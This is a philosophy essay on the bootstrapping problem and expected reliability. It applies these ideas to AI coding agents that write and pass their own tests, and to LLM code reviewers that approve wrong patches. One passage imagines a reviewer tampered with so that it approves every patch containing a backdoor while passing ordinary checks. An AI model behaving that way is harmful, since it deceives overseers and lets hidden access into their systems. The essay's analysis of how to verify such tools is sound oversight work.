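A credulist gains little by giving up transmission and keeping closure. Roxanne would still have justification to believe that the gauge was right, but it would have to come from somewhere other than the inference, and she has no other information. If the credulist says that she has this justification by default, then she has a reason to trust the gauge that doesn't depend on its readings, which is close to what the incredulist was asking for.

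So the credulist needs to reject closure itself. Barnett defends closure by considering which attitudes Roxanne could take to the claim that the gauge is right. She believes that the tank is full and can see the needle at "full", so it would be absurd for her to deny the claim and nearly as absurd to have no opinion. If some attitude must be justified, only belief is left. This argument relies on an assumption Barnett calls *Existence*, which is that given a person's total evidence, there is always at least one attitude, and possibly several, that she can justifiably take to any claim.

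Some philosophers reject Existence. Barnett reports that James Pryor told him he wants to deny closure in this way, and Barnett thinks Yuval Avnur's work can be read similarly. The drawback is that a person could be unjustified whatever she thought about a question, even if she suspended judgment.

Titelbaum describes another way to give up closure, which makes justification relative to the alternatives a person is considering. When Roxanne first looks at the gauge, she considers only alternatives in which it is right, such as its reading "full" when the tank is full. Once she asks whether the gauge can be trusted, she also considers alternatives in which it is wrong, and she has no justification for ruling those out. This explains how she could be justified in her belief about the tank but not in believing that the gauge is accurate. But it seems odd that a passenger could take away her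 justification for the belief about the tank just by asking whether the gauge works.

Nobody could plausibly say that Roxanne was justified in trusting the gauge on Day One but not on Day Six. A credulist might instead accept each of her ten beliefs separately but refuse to let her combine them into the conclusion that the gauge made no errors in ten days. This has some appeal because small risks add up. A reader can be justified in believing each sentence of a long history book without being justified in believing that the book contains no mistakes.

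Barnett replies that ten readings are too few for this. If a gauge is right 99.9% of the time, the chance of ten correct readings in a row is still 99%. So if Roxanne has the confidence in each reading that such a gauge warrants, she should also be very confident that all ten are correct.

That figure is generous. If she treats the gauge as right 95% of the time, and errors on different days are independent, the chance of a perfect run drops to about 60%. She could then reasonably refuse to believe that the record is perfect, but she should still be about 99% sure that at least eight readings were right. A gauge that gave one of five possible readings at random would do that well only about once in 13,000 runs, so she can bootstrap from a slightly imperfect record nearly as well as from a perfect one.

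**The gauge is reliable.** The last step is inductive, since a perfect record supports the conclusion without entailing it. Barnett appeals to *inductive closure*, the principle that someone who justifiably believes the premise of an inductive argument, and can tell that the argument is strong, has justification to believe its conclusion. He notes that the principle needs an exception for people who have evidence against the conclusion. For example, you may know that every ball drawn from an urn so far has been white, but a reliable source may have told you that there is a black one inside. Roxanne has no evidence against the gauge's reliability.

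Her argument would be very strong if she were entitled to its premise. Suppose the gauge has five possible readings, "empty", "¼", "½", "¾" and "full", and shows one at random. Its chance of being right ten times in a row is (1/5)¹⁰, or about one in ten million. For a gauge that was right half the time, the chance would still be only about one in a thousand.

Barnett compares this with a "stunningly anti-reliable" gauge, which is wrong 99.99999% of the time. Roxanne would have to read such a gauge daily for 19,000 years to have an even chance of seeing one correct reading. If she believes that today's reading was correct, she can hardly have an open mind about whether her gauge is of this kind. A single correct reading from that gauge is about as improbable as ten in a row from a gauge that guesses. So if she believes that the ten readings were correct, she can hardly have an open mind about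 whether her gauge guesses.

Jonathan Weisberg's solution to the bootstrapping problem fits most naturally with rejecting this last step. In Barnett's account, Vogel accepts the step for Roxanne but rejects a similar step for someone testing a basic rule of inference, and Pryor rejects a similar step for perception. Rejecting the step in Roxanne's case would leave her in a strange state of mind. She would be entitled to believe that the gauge had been right ten times out of ten, and also to wonder whether it had been right only by chance.

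Barnett concludes that it is better to give up the belief Roxanne formed on Day One. His argument is strong against credulists who accept all the principles it uses, but it doesn't refute someone who would rather give up Existence. It also depends on the judgment that Roxanne's conclusion is unjustified, which not everyone shares.

### How credulists try to stop it

In 2010, Weisberg proposed a rule of inductive reasoning called No Feedback. It applies when someone infers intermediate conclusions from her evidence and uses them to argue for a further claim. Under this rule, her argument is defeated if it works only when it makes the claim probable to a certain degree, and the original evidence would not make the claim that probable without the intermediate conclusions.

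*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* illustrates the idea with ravens. After seeing 100 black ravens, you may infer that the next one will be black. But you may not then count this unseen raven as evidence, predict the colour of the 102nd from 101 black ravens, and repeat the step until you have as much evidence as you like. Roxanne does much the same. Her original evidence is a list of needle positions, which doesn't support the claim that the gauge is reliable. It seems to support that claim only after she adds her beliefs about the fuel, which she inferred from the needle.

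No Feedback rules out some bad reasoning that the plain incredulist principle allows. Weisberg describes a driver, Charlie, who already knows that his gauge is reliable and uses Roxanne's method to convince himself that it is "super-reliable". Charlie had prior justification for trusting the gauge, so the incredulist principle allows this, but No Feedback doesn't. To handle such cases, Barnett has to add a stronger principle that limits how confident a person may become in a report as well as when she may believe it.

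It is less clear that a rule about induction can handle Titelbaum's variant of the Roxanne case, in which she knows from the start that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. After one reading, she can believe that the tank is full, deduce that the gauge was right, and then deduce that it is always right, without using induction. Responding to an objection from Roger White, Weisberg allowed that one might reject the step from "the tank is full" to "the gauge was right", which would mean rejecting closure too.

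Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, argue instead that No Feedback forbids too much. They call Weisberg's blanket rejection of this type of reasoning "both unwarranted and unwelcome", and hold that fairly modest restrictions on such reasoning would save reliabilism from the argument. They take these restrictions from an older debate in the philosophy of science. Among other works, they cite one by Clark Glymour, who held that scientists may use a theory to interpret the evidence they are testing it with, as long as the evidence could have turned out not to fit the theory. Roxanne's scoring method fails that condition, since every possible reading counts in the gauge's favour.

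Titelbaum builds a whole test for theories of justification around this thought. He starts from an old idea: if an investigation cannot undermine a conclusion, it cannot support it either. A "no-lose investigation" of a claim is one that meets three conditions:

- Before it begins, the claim is not justified for the investigator.
- She knows in advance that it will not leave her with justification to believe that the claim is false.
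- She also knows in advance that, if the claim is true, it will leave her with justification to believe it.

Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification would make no-lose investigations impossible, apart from a few special cases, such as those involving memory loss. In his example, a king has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to entertain the court with stories of his conquests, which must be true if he has had any and convincing inventions if he has not. The jester talks all evening, and every story happens to be true. It would be absurd for the king to think he now had good reason to believe the rumour, because he had arranged to hear the same sort of stories either way. If Roxanne's method could justify her conclusion, and she understood this beforehand, she too would be carrying out a no-lose investigation.

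This diagnosis best captures what is wrong with Roxanne's record. It is less useful to a credulist, because it shows that a theory that allows Roxanne's reasoning must be wrong somewhere, but not which of Barnett's premises to reject. An incredulist can accept the ban on no-lose investigations and explain it by saying that Roxanne should not have believed the readings.

Reliabilists have also tried to use their own theory to show that Roxanne's reasoning is flawed. Weatherson (2009), in *A Reductio for Reliabilism*, discusses Hilary Kornblith's proposal to assess the reliability of Roxanne's procedure as a whole. Someone who used the procedure on a bad gauge would also conclude that the gauge was reliable. On this view, the procedure is unreliable because it doesn't distinguish good devices from bad ones, so the belief it produces is unjustified.

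Weatherson objects that a single belief can result from more than one process. A cook who makes beans and then rice finishes both making the rice and making the meal when the rice is done. Likewise, someone who concludes that a device has been right the last 26 times completes a long, unreliable process of checking the device against its own output. She also completes a short process of deducing that conclusion from beliefs she already has. The short process is very reliable, given that reliabilists count those beliefs as knowledge. So if every product of a reliable process is justified and every product of an unreliable process is unjustified, her belief is both justified and unjustified, which is a contradiction.

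This defeats only versions of reliabilism that include both of those principles. Alvin Goldman, for example, came to require evidential support as well as reliability. But as Weatherson points out, anyone who adds such a requirement no longer has to say that Roxanne's belief about the tank was justified, and so doesn't need Kornblith's solution.

*Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* recommends an addition of this kind, on which a belief is justified only if the method behind it is reliable and has also passed enough tests against the person's other methods. The person doesn't have to remember the tests or even to have noticed them. Most drivers meet this condition without trying, because they would notice if the car ran out of fuel with the needle at "½", or if the tank took only a few gallons when the gauge read "empty". Roxanne doesn't meet it, so her belief about the tank is unjustified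 from the beginning. In practice the condition comes close to incredulism, though a driver can meet it without being able to give any reason for trusting her gauge.

### Accepting the conclusion

In 2003, James Van Cleve argued instead that philosophers may have to accept bootstrapping, because any theory strict enough to rule it out will also rule out most of what people know. He thinks coherentists, who hold that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together, face the same problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, someone could assemble a coherent set of beliefs by following exactly Roxanne's steps, and the only difference would be that all the beliefs became knowledge at the same moment.

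One objection to bootstrapping is that it would also help people with worthless methods. William Alston thought that circular arguments of this kind can in principle justify their conclusions, but he admitted that the same is true of crystal-ball gazing: if it is reliable, its track record can be used to show that it is. Such an argument therefore doesn't help a person tell good sources from bad.

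This position has more moderate versions. Melchior (2020), in *The persuasiveness puzzle about bootstrapping*, describes Michael Bergmann's view that bootstrapping is a fault only when somebody doubts the source or ought to doubt it. Peter Markie similarly thinks that Roxanne's reasoning is a perfectly good way to acquire knowledge, but seems bad because it would never convince a sceptic. Cohen replied that the reasoning isn't persuasive even to the person doing it. And in the original story, nobody has challenged the gauge. Roxanne doesn't know whether it is reliable, and it still seems that looking at it for ten days shouldn't help her find out.

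### Perception and memory

Van Cleve's warning about scepticism is the strongest objection to incredulism. Roxanne could check her gauge with a dipstick, but a person has no independent way to check her senses, because she would need them to read the result.

Cohen's *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (2010) describes someone who tests her colour vision by looking at a series of cards. One looks red to her, so she believes that it is red, and she notes that her vision was correct. After doing the same with the rest, she infers that her colour vision is reliable. Cohen thinks it absurd that this could justify her conclusion. She could ask other people about the cards, but then she would be relying on her hearing. If she needed prior justification for trusting her senses in general, it is hard to see where she could get it, and without it she would not be justified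 in believing that there were any cards.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the general difficulty as a version of the ancient problem of the criterion. Suppose that a person can know something through a source only if she first knows that the source is reliable, and that she can know this only if she first knows that some of its reports are true. She might use another source to check them, but she must check that source too. Because she has a limited number of sources, she will eventually return to one she has already used.

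Altschul (2012), in *Entitlement, Justification, and the Bootstrapping Problem*, makes the familiar objection that philosophers who respond to bootstrapping by requiring prior knowledge of reliability demand too much sophistication. Melchior cites developmental research suggesting that children have beliefs about the world in their first year, but can form explicit beliefs about the reliability of their senses only at around four. He also thinks they come to believe their senses are reliable through a complicated kind of bootstrapping.

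Barnett replies by limiting incredulism to external sources, such as gauges and other people. He is a credulist about a person's own perception, memory and reasoning, which she may rely on without first having justification to believe that they are reliable. He mentions other possible answers to the sceptic, such as that belief in one's own faculties is justified by default, or that the reliability of the senses best explains why experience is so coherent. He doubts that the appeal to coherence would work for memory or reasoning, since a person has to use her memory to judge that her past experience was coherent, and has to reason to find the best explanation of anything.

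Under this reply, Roxanne can still buy a dipstick and read it. But the reply creates a problem for Barnett, who finds nothing wrong with bootstrapping beyond the trust in an unverified source. If a person may rely on her eyes without verifying them, he should find nothing wrong with using them to verify themselves, and he accepts that this could be legitimate. He then has difficulty explaining why Cohen's card test seems as worthless as Roxanne's ten days.

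Barnett also has to explain why faculties and instruments should be treated so differently. Thomas Reid thought that they should not be, and compared using reasoning to prove that reasoning can be trusted to asking a man of doubtful honesty whether he is honest. Barnett only sketches his answer in the paper on circularity and leaves the defence to other work. One consideration in his favour is that a person who stops relying on a gauge still has ways to find out about it, whereas if she stopped relying on perception, memory and reasoning all at once, she would have no way to find out about anything.

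The threat of scepticism therefore supports credulism about AI systems less than it first seems to. A coding agent is an external source in any ordinary sense, so a developer can require evidence before trusting it without also having to require evidence before trusting her eyes.

### When one model writes the code and its tests

Programmers check code with tests, short programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. A coding agent often writes both the code and the tests, runs the tests and reports that they pass. This looks like Roxanne reading her gauge and counting the reading as accurate. Applying the bootstrapping arguments to coding agents is an inference, and the comparison is only partly right.

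Suppose a shop wants free delivery on orders of $50 or more, but the model misreads this as "more than $50". It writes code that charges for delivery on an order of exactly $50, and a test that checks for that charge. The test passes, which shows the developer that the code matches the model's interpretation of the rule, but not that it does what the shop wants.

The test result is independent evidence that the code does what the test requires. The program that executes the code doesn't rely on the model's claims, and a typing error or a wrong variable could have made the test fail. In Titelbaum's terms, this investigation could have been lost. The result isn't evidence that the model understood the request, because a misreading would affect both the code and the test's expected result. Someone who treated it as such evidence would be relying on the model's own view of the right answer to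 confirm that the model was right.

An invented example shows how the two combine. Suppose a model writes 100 patches, of which 70 are right, 20 contain slips and 10 correctly implement a misreading of the task. Its own tests catch all the slips but none of the misreadings, so 80 patches pass, of which 70 are right. Passing the tests therefore raises the chance that a given patch is right from 70% to 87.5%, which is more than Roxanne gained from ten days of readings. More tests based on the same misreadings would not raise it further. If the developer used the passes to judge how reliable the model is, she would count 80 successes instead of 70, and the extra ten would come from bootstrapping.

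The comparison with Roxanne is exact when, for example, a model writes a test by running its finished code and recording the output as the expected result. Programmers use such tests effectively to detect whether a later change alters the code's behaviour. But the tests give no evidence that the original behaviour was correct, because any code that gives the same output each time would pass a test made this way.

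Titelbaum complains that philosophers who call the dipstick an "independent" check rarely explain what makes it independent. For tests, a workable answer is that the expected result should not depend on the model having been right about the matter being tested. The developer might take the expected result from an example in the original request, a published standard, or an older program that people have used for years without trouble. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* suggests that engineers probably checked the first radar speed gun in a similar way, by driving a car along a measured stretch of road and timing it with a stopwatch.

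A developer can see for herself that some requirements must hold, without relying on an outside source. For example, if a program compresses a file and then restores it, the restored file should be identical to the original. The model can write a test for this without her having to trust it about the right answer, but she does need to read the test to confirm that it checks this requirement.

If the developer has only the agent's message that the tests passed, she is trusting the agent about the run as well as the expected results, so even her evidence against slips depends on the agent's report. If she runs the tests herself, she no longer has to rely on that report. To catch the mistake about delivery charges, she would also have to compare the expected charge for a $50 order with what the shop asked for.

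## How much weight an unverified report deserves

A developer who follows the incredulist's advice will not believe an unverified reviewer's verdict on her patch. But she shouldn't ignore it either, because she has no more evidence that the reviewer is worthless than that it is reliable. Barnett works out how confident she should be in the verdict.

### Expected reliability

Suppose a developer uses an AI code reviewer whose verdicts are either right 95% of the time or no better than coin flips. She has no evidence about which is true, so she considers the two equally likely. Before the reviewer processes her patch, she should therefore give its verdict a 72.5% chance of being right, which is the average of 95% and 50%.

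The reviewer has a 47.5% chance (50% × 95%) of being the good kind and giving a right verdict, and a 25% chance (50% × 50%) of being the coin-flipping kind and being right by luck. Its verdict therefore has a 72.5% chance of being right.

This figure is the reviewer's *expected reliability*, the average of the reliabilities it might have, each weighted by its probability for the user. If there are more than two possibilities, the sum has more terms:

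expected reliability = Σ *r* × Pr(the source's reliability is *r*)

The calculation assumes that someone who knows a source is 95% reliable, and knows nothing else relevant, should be 95% confident in its next answer. This is an instance of David Lewis's Principal Principle, that people should match their confidence to the objective chances they know about. Barnett and Roger White independently chose the name "expected reliability" by analogy with "expected utility" in decision theory. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers* (2009), White asks whether a person should regard her own beliefs, like other people's, as readings from a more or less accurate instrument.

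According to Barnett's principle, a person is justified in giving a neutral report a credence (degree of confidence) equal to the source's prior expected reliability. If the developer thought her patch was as likely to fail as to work, the reviewer's approval should leave her 72.5% confident that it works.

### Reports that are not neutral

A report is *neutral* if the user has no reason to think it more or less likely to be true than the opposite report from the same source would have been. In symbols, where S(*p*) means that the source reports that *p*, the condition is

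Pr(*p* | S(*p*)) = Pr(not-*p* | S(not-*p*)).

Barnett proves that this condition can fail only if the claim and its opposite are not equally likely to begin with, or if the source is more prone to one kind of error than the other.

Most patches are not even bets. Perhaps the developer already thinks that this one is 80% likely to work, because the agent that wrote it usually fixes such bugs correctly. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives her new confidence. If *R* is the reviewer's expected reliability and *c* is her confidence before the review, then her confidence after an approval should be

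*Rc* / (*Rc* + (1 − *R*)(1 − *c*)).

With *R* at 0.725 and *c* at 0.8, this comes to about 91%. If 1,000 such patches were split evenly between the two kinds of reviewer, the reviewers would approve 580 of the 800 that work and 55 of the 200 that don't, so 580 of the 635 approvals would be right. A rejection would have lowered her confidence from 80% to about 60%, and she should still have thought the patch more likely to work than not.

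Because the formula includes *c*, it takes the developer's other evidence into account. A cruder rule can ignore such evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* discusses the proposal that a person's confidence in her conclusion should equal how reliable she expects her judgment to be. Suppose Anton and Ana draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence, and only Anton has reasoned correctly. Both then learn that people in their condition are right 60% of the time. Under this rule, each should be 60% confident in his or her own conclusion, regardless of which one the evidence supports.

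The formula still assumes that the reviewer recognises working and broken patches equally well, which real reviewers often don't. In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort accepted 33 of the 35 correct patches but also 25 of the 55 wrong ones. The average of its success rates on the two groups is 74%, close to the imaginary reviewer's 72.5%, but its approvals deserve much less weight than its rejections. If a patch has an even chance of being right, an approval should raise that chance only to 67.5%, while a rejection should lower it to about 9.5%.

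*Beyond Consensus* (2025) found an even stronger tendency to approve in models that judged feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Approval from such a judge could raise a 50% chance that an output is valid to 57% at most. To apply the formula to sources like these, a user needs the share of true claims the source affirms, which replaces *R*, and the share of false claims it affirms, which replaces 1 − *R*.

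### What checking adds

Suppose the developer independently checks ten of the imaginary reviewer's verdicts and finds all ten correct. A 95% reviewer has about a 60% chance of getting all ten right (0.95¹⁰), while a coin flipper has about a 0.1% chance (0.5¹⁰). Since she first considered the two kinds equally likely, the probability that she has the 95% reviewer is now about 99.8%. If one of the ten verdicts had been wrong, the probability would be about 97%.

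Its expected reliability has risen from 72.5% to about 95%, so its approvals now count for more:

| Chance that the patch works, before the review | After approval by the unchecked reviewer | After approval by the same reviewer with ten checked verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82% |
| 50% | 72.5% | 95% |
| 80% | 91% | 99% |

The developer can learn from outcomes in this way even if her method of checking them is imperfect. If the method is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of the reviewer's, ten agreements still make it about 99.6% likely that she has the good reviewer. She does need some reason to think that the method is that accurate. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, point out that trust in outcomes needs a justification too, which could lead to an endless regress.

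The choice of patches matters as well. If all ten were sound, a reviewer that approved everything would also have scored ten out of ten. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using human-labelled cases to estimate a judge's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect answers.

If the developer scores ten verdicts by trusting the reviewer, as Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, the scores give her no evidence about the reviewer, and the probability that she has the good one stays at 50%. Barnett shows that a person can also make Roxanne's mistake in small steps, without ever fully believing a report. Over 1,000 verdicts, the good reviewer would be right about 950 times and the coin flipper about 500 times. If the developer considers the two equally likely, she should expect 725 right verdicts. If she is 80% confident in each verdict, she expects 800, which makes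 sense only if she already considers the good reviewer twice as likely as the coin flipper.

Asking the same question again doesn't verify a report, because a source can repeat the same mistake. Shen and colleagues repeated 20 of the high-effort Opus reviews and got the same verdict every time, even though the reviewer had missed many of the wrong patches. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) describes the extreme case, a judge that would score perfectly for consistency by always preferring whichever of two answers comes first.

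A user can learn about a source without checking it, though, if she has other evidence about what it reports. When the reviewer approves a patch that the developer already thought was 80% likely to work, her probability that she has the good reviewer should rise from 50% to about 61%. If she had thought the patch was only 50% likely to work, that probability should have stayed at 50%. This isn't bootstrapping, because her 80% estimate didn't come from the reviewer.

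Adjusting trust in a source after each of its reports on a single question can make beliefs less accurate. Von Sydow and colleagues discuss a model by Eric Olsson in which people revise both their belief in a claim and their trust in its source after every report. In earlier simulations by the same researchers, each agent received ten reports about one claim. Agents who started with no useful information about the claim gained nothing by adjusting their trust, and often ended up with slightly less accurate beliefs than agents whose trust stayed fixed. The first few reports shaped the agents' beliefs, which they then used to judge the later reports.

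### A source that is always right or always wrong

Barnett imagines Alice on a version of the puzzle island where everyone is either always right or always wrong. She asks a man whether it will rain, and he says yes. She has no idea which sort he is, so his expected reliability is 50% × 100% + 50% × 0%, or 50%. His answer should not change her confidence in rain. If it made her more confident, she would also have to become more confident that he is always right, and her only reason would be that he had said something.

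Barnett's principle about degrees of confidence forbids Alice to do this, but incredulism alone doesn't, because she stops short of believing him.

An AI reviewer that was equally likely to be always right or always wrong would be in the same position as the islander. If the developer thought a patch was 80% likely to work, she should still think so after either verdict. The same is true if she knows that the reviewer decides by flipping a coin. But she could learn whether the first reviewer is always right or always wrong by checking one verdict, and then rely on its verdicts or their opposites, while no amount of checking would make the coin flipper useful.

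### Where the starting probabilities come from

The example assumes that the two kinds of reviewer are equally likely. A developer has no such figure for a new model, which makes it hard to choose a starting estimate. If she treats every reliability from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the model's expected reliability is 50%, and its reports deserve no weight. If she assumes that the model is no worse than chance and treats every reliability from 50% to 100% as equally likely, its expected reliability is 75%. She has no evidence for either assumption, but her choice between them determines whether she should treat the model's approval as evidence.

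Checking a source makes the choice of starting point matter much less. After ten correct verdicts, both starting points give an expected reliability of about 92%, close to the 95% in the original example. So the problem of priors is most serious for sources that nobody has checked, which are the ones in dispute.

Tests of similar models can give some guidance on how much weight a new model's reports deserve. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight models as judges of other models' answers. The more accurate models were also less sensitive to the order in which two answers appeared. Reversing the order changed 32% of one small model's verdicts, but only 14.7% of a stronger one's. A developer who knew a new model's general ability could use this pattern to estimate how well it would judge, though with caution, since the pattern comes from a single dataset and a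 single group of models.

The results from Shen and colleagues are closer to her case. Across their nine combinations of model and effort, the average of the success rates on correct and wrong patches ranged from 58% to 74%. Given those figures, she should doubt that her reviewer is the 95% kind, at least for patches that already pass ordinary tests. An incredulist would count them as independent evidence about the reviewer.

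### When reliability varies

A source can be much more reliable in some cases than in others, and a single figure for its reliability can obscure this. In *Second Guessing*, Roush defends a related rule that a person should match her confidence in her own judgment to how reliable she believes it is. Even in a single case, many facts bear on that reliability. For example, someone who may have taken a mind-altering drug has to consider how likely it is that she took it, how often it causes mistakes, whether she reacts to it like other people, and whether it affects the kind of thinking she has just done.

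The developer can ask similar questions about a reviewer. Shen and colleagues found that Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort. In 18 of its 90 low-effort reviews, it gave a verdict without any intermediate reasoning, and all 18 were approvals. When it seemed to be recalling the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in other reviews, although the difficulty of the patches might explain the difference.

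*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) warns that differences in a judge's error rate across groups of items can distort an evaluation, and proposes a method that allows for them. If the developer has checked ten verdicts on small display fixes, she still knows little about how the reviewer handles database changes. She can keep separate records for different kinds of patch, but each record will then contain fewer checked verdicts.

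A source that errs on purpose where errors matter most is harder to deal with. Suppose the developer gives a 2% probability to a third possibility, that someone has tampered with the reviewer so that it performs like the 95% reviewer on ordinary patches but approves every patch that contains a certain backdoor (a hidden way into the system). She divides the other 98% equally between the 95% reviewer and the coin flipper. Ten correct verdicts on ordinary patches all but eliminate the coin flipper, but they are just as likely from the tampered reviewer as from the good one. The probability of tampering therefore rises from 2% to about 4%, and more checks on ordinary patches would never bring it down. She would have to test the reviewer on patches that contain the backdoor, and she may not know what to look for.

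### From confidence to belief

Credulism and incredulism are views about belief, whereas expected reliability determines only how confident a person should be. Barnett connects the two by assuming that belief requires high confidence and that high confidence is enough for belief. Given the first assumption, the developer may believe a neutral report only if the source's expected reliability is high. It can be high only if she is justified in high confidence that the source is reliable. By the second assumption, she is then justified in believing that it is reliable, as incredulism requires.

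Barnett admits that these assumptions are controversial. Some philosophers think people shouldn't believe outright that their lottery ticket has lost, even when it almost certainly has. If they are right, the developer might be 95% confident in a well-tested reviewer's verdict without being justified in believing it outright.

Suppose also that belief requires 90% confidence. A developer who is 80% confident that her patch works does not yet believe it. The unchecked reviewer's approval raises her confidence to 91%, so now she does, although she still thinks there is a substantial chance that the reviewer is a coin flipper. An incredulist can reply that the developer isn't trusting the reviewer in Barnett's sense, because she had other good reasons to think that the patch works. But those reasons alone were not enough for belief, so even a strict incredulist may have to accept that an unverified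 report can lead someone to believe a claim they otherwise wouldn't.

### What credulists and incredulists still disagree about

If credulists and incredulists both think in degrees of belief, they can accept the same formula and agree about what ten checked verdicts show, but still disagree about the starting probabilities. A credulist may say that a person is entitled to start with a high expected reliability for sources of the right kind, even without evidence for it. An incredulist will ask what entitles her to start at 95% instead of 72.5% or 50%.

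Graham's weak principle falls between these positions. It gives a hearer only some justification for believing what she is told, which seems to imply that an unknown speaker's expected reliability should start above 50%. An incredulist could accept that, since a starting point of 55% would not justify believing a neutral report.

A credulist who starts at 95% may not count as a credulist by Barnett's definition, because on his assumptions she could start there only if she already had the prior justification that incredulism demands. The two sides would then disagree only about whether she can have this justification by default or must get it from experience. She could avoid this by claiming that the report itself justifies more confidence than the source's expected reliability does. But then she would have to explain why Alice isn't justified in becoming more confident in the islander just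 by listening to him.

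## Whether the ban covers only what a source says about itself

Credulists and incredulists disagree about trust in general, but nearly all of them think it is wrong to ask a source whether it is reliable and believe the answer. In Barnett's example, Raymond visits the puzzle island, where some people always answer correctly, some always answer incorrectly and some answer at random. He meets a man and has no idea which kind he is. Raymond asks him whether he always answers correctly, and believes him when he says yes.

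Raymond's belief is unjustified even if it happens to be true, but people disagree about why. One explanation is that the man was talking about himself, in which case the narrow ban may be enough. Barnett defends another explanation, that nobody had verified the man. This leads to the broad ban, because it means Raymond should not have believed him about the weather either. Someone could also accept both explanations.

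### The case for a special fault

A credulist has to find something special about Raymond's question. Otherwise his trust could be one of the cases that she allows.

Thomas Reid's remark about asking a man of doubtful honesty whether he is honest suggests that a question helps to check a source only if good and bad sources would answer it differently. A man who is always right and a man who is always wrong will both say that they always answer correctly. If Raymond had asked whether two and two make four, a single answer would have shown which of the two he was talking to.

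Raymond's question still has some use. In 1992 Keith DeRose defended Descartes, who had used reason to show that reason is trustworthy. DeRose pointed out that using a faculty can reveal that it is unreliable, so a favourable result may have some value. Self-verification is better in this respect than Roxanne's ten days with her fuel gauge, because the man Raymond asked could have said no, while no reading could have counted against the gauge.

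Suppose Raymond was equally likely to have met any of 90 people, 30 of each sort. All 30 who are always right would say yes, as would all 30 who are always wrong and about 15 of the 30 who guess. That makes 75 people, of whom 30 are always right. Raymond's confidence that he has met a reliable person should rise from 33% to 40%.

But his confidence that the man is always wrong should rise by the same amount. The man's expected reliability stays at 50%, so his reports are still no evidence about the weather. Barnett shows that the same happens whenever a user thinks a source is as likely to be 90% reliable as 10% reliable, 80% as 20%, and so on. Almost no favourable report that such a source makes about itself will raise its expected reliability. The exceptions are contrived, such as a claim to be 100%, 80% or 0% reliable.

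### The case for a general fault

Barnett's own explanation is simpler. Raymond isn't justified in believing this man about anything, including whether the man is reliable. If Raymond had asked whether the bridge ahead was safe, believing the answer would have been just as rash.

Now suppose Raymond has independent evidence, because a ferryman he has good reason to trust has told him that 99 of every 100 people on the island always answer correctly. Raymond may now believe what the man says about the bridge. He may also believe that the man is reliable, and it does no harm that the man says so himself. The man is still talking about himself, which suggests that the fault in the original case lay elsewhere.

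A credulist can reply that the narrow ban applies only to unverified sources, so it doesn't forbid this belief either. That is true, but she then has to explain why a source needs verification when it reports on itself but not when it reports on anything else.

The comparison with ordinary reports also favours Barnett. Raymond cannot tell the best source from the worst by asking his question, but he cannot do so by asking about the weather either if he has no other way to find out whether it will rain. In the example with 90 people, the man's yes raised a 33% probability to 40%. If Raymond had thought rain 33% likely and the man had predicted it, the probability should have stayed at 33%. So on this island, the man's answer about himself is more informative than his forecast.

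Barnett's conclusion is about justified belief. He leaves open whether someone who relies on self-verification also fails to gain knowledge for some further reason, for example because she could too easily have been wrong.

### Carol and the selection effect

Barnett uses another visitor, Carol, to show that a source's word about itself often deserves less credence than its word about other things, even though the general explanation might suggest that both deserve the same.

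On Carol's island, some people are always right and the rest guess, which makes them right half the time. Two islanders, A and B, are each equally likely to be of either sort. Carol asks A about B, and A says that B is always right. She should be 75% confident of this, because A has a 75% chance of being right and his two possible answers are equally trustworthy.

Now suppose she asks A about himself instead, and he says that he is always right. If he is, he was certain to say so, and if he guesses, he had a 50% chance of saying so. Bayes' theorem gives

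(1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + ½ × ½) = 2/3.

A's word about himself deserves less credence than his word about B, although he was equally likely to answer each question correctly.

The reason is easier to see with 400 men like A, of whom 200 are always right and 200 guess. When Carol asks them about strangers like B, the guessers make about 100 mistakes. In about 50 of these they say that a stranger who guesses is always right, and in the other 50 they say that a stranger who is always right only guesses. When she asks the men about themselves, the guessers again make about 100 mistakes, but every mistake is a claim to be always right, because a guesser who says "I only guess" is telling the truth. About 300 men now claim to be always right, and only 200 of them are.

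Barnett calls this selection bias, but *selection effect* is a safer name here because it doesn't imply that anyone is biased in the usual sense. The guessers choose at random, and their errors about themselves are all favorable because an unreliable source can be wrong about its own reliability only by saying it is reliable.

An unverified source is more believable when it admits a fault than when it praises itself. If A tells Carol that he guesses, she can be certain that it is true, because a man who is always right would never say it. Read literally, both bans would forbid her to believe him, since nobody has verified A and he is talking about himself. Both therefore need an exception, or an interpretation on which Carol isn't trusting A. On that interpretation, she infers that he guesses because only a guesser would give that answer, so her conclusion doesn't depend on his being reliable.

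### When the self-report is the stronger one

The selection effect doesn't always count against a source. Let *q* be the probability, before A speaks, that he is always right. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a report supports a claim. It is the chance that A would make the claim if it were true, divided by the chance that he would make it if it were false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the updated odds.

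When A claims to be always right, the ratio is 1 divided by ½, which is 2 whatever the value of *q*.

Compare an unrelated claim that Carol also gives probability *q*. If it is true, A will affirm it if he is always right, and half the time if he guesses, which gives a total chance of *q* + ½(1 − *q*), or ½(1 + *q*). If it is false, only a guesser could affirm it, and the chance is ½(1 − *q*). The likelihood ratio is

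(1 + *q*) / (1 − *q*).

This is greater than 2 when 1 + *q* > 2 − 2*q*, or *q* > 1/3. A's word about himself is weaker than his word about other things when *q* is above 1/3, and stronger when *q* is below 1/3.

| Probability of the claim before A speaks (*q*) | After A claims to be always right | After A affirms an unrelated claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 33% | 27% |
| 33⅓% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 67% | 75% |
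| 80% | 89% | 97% |

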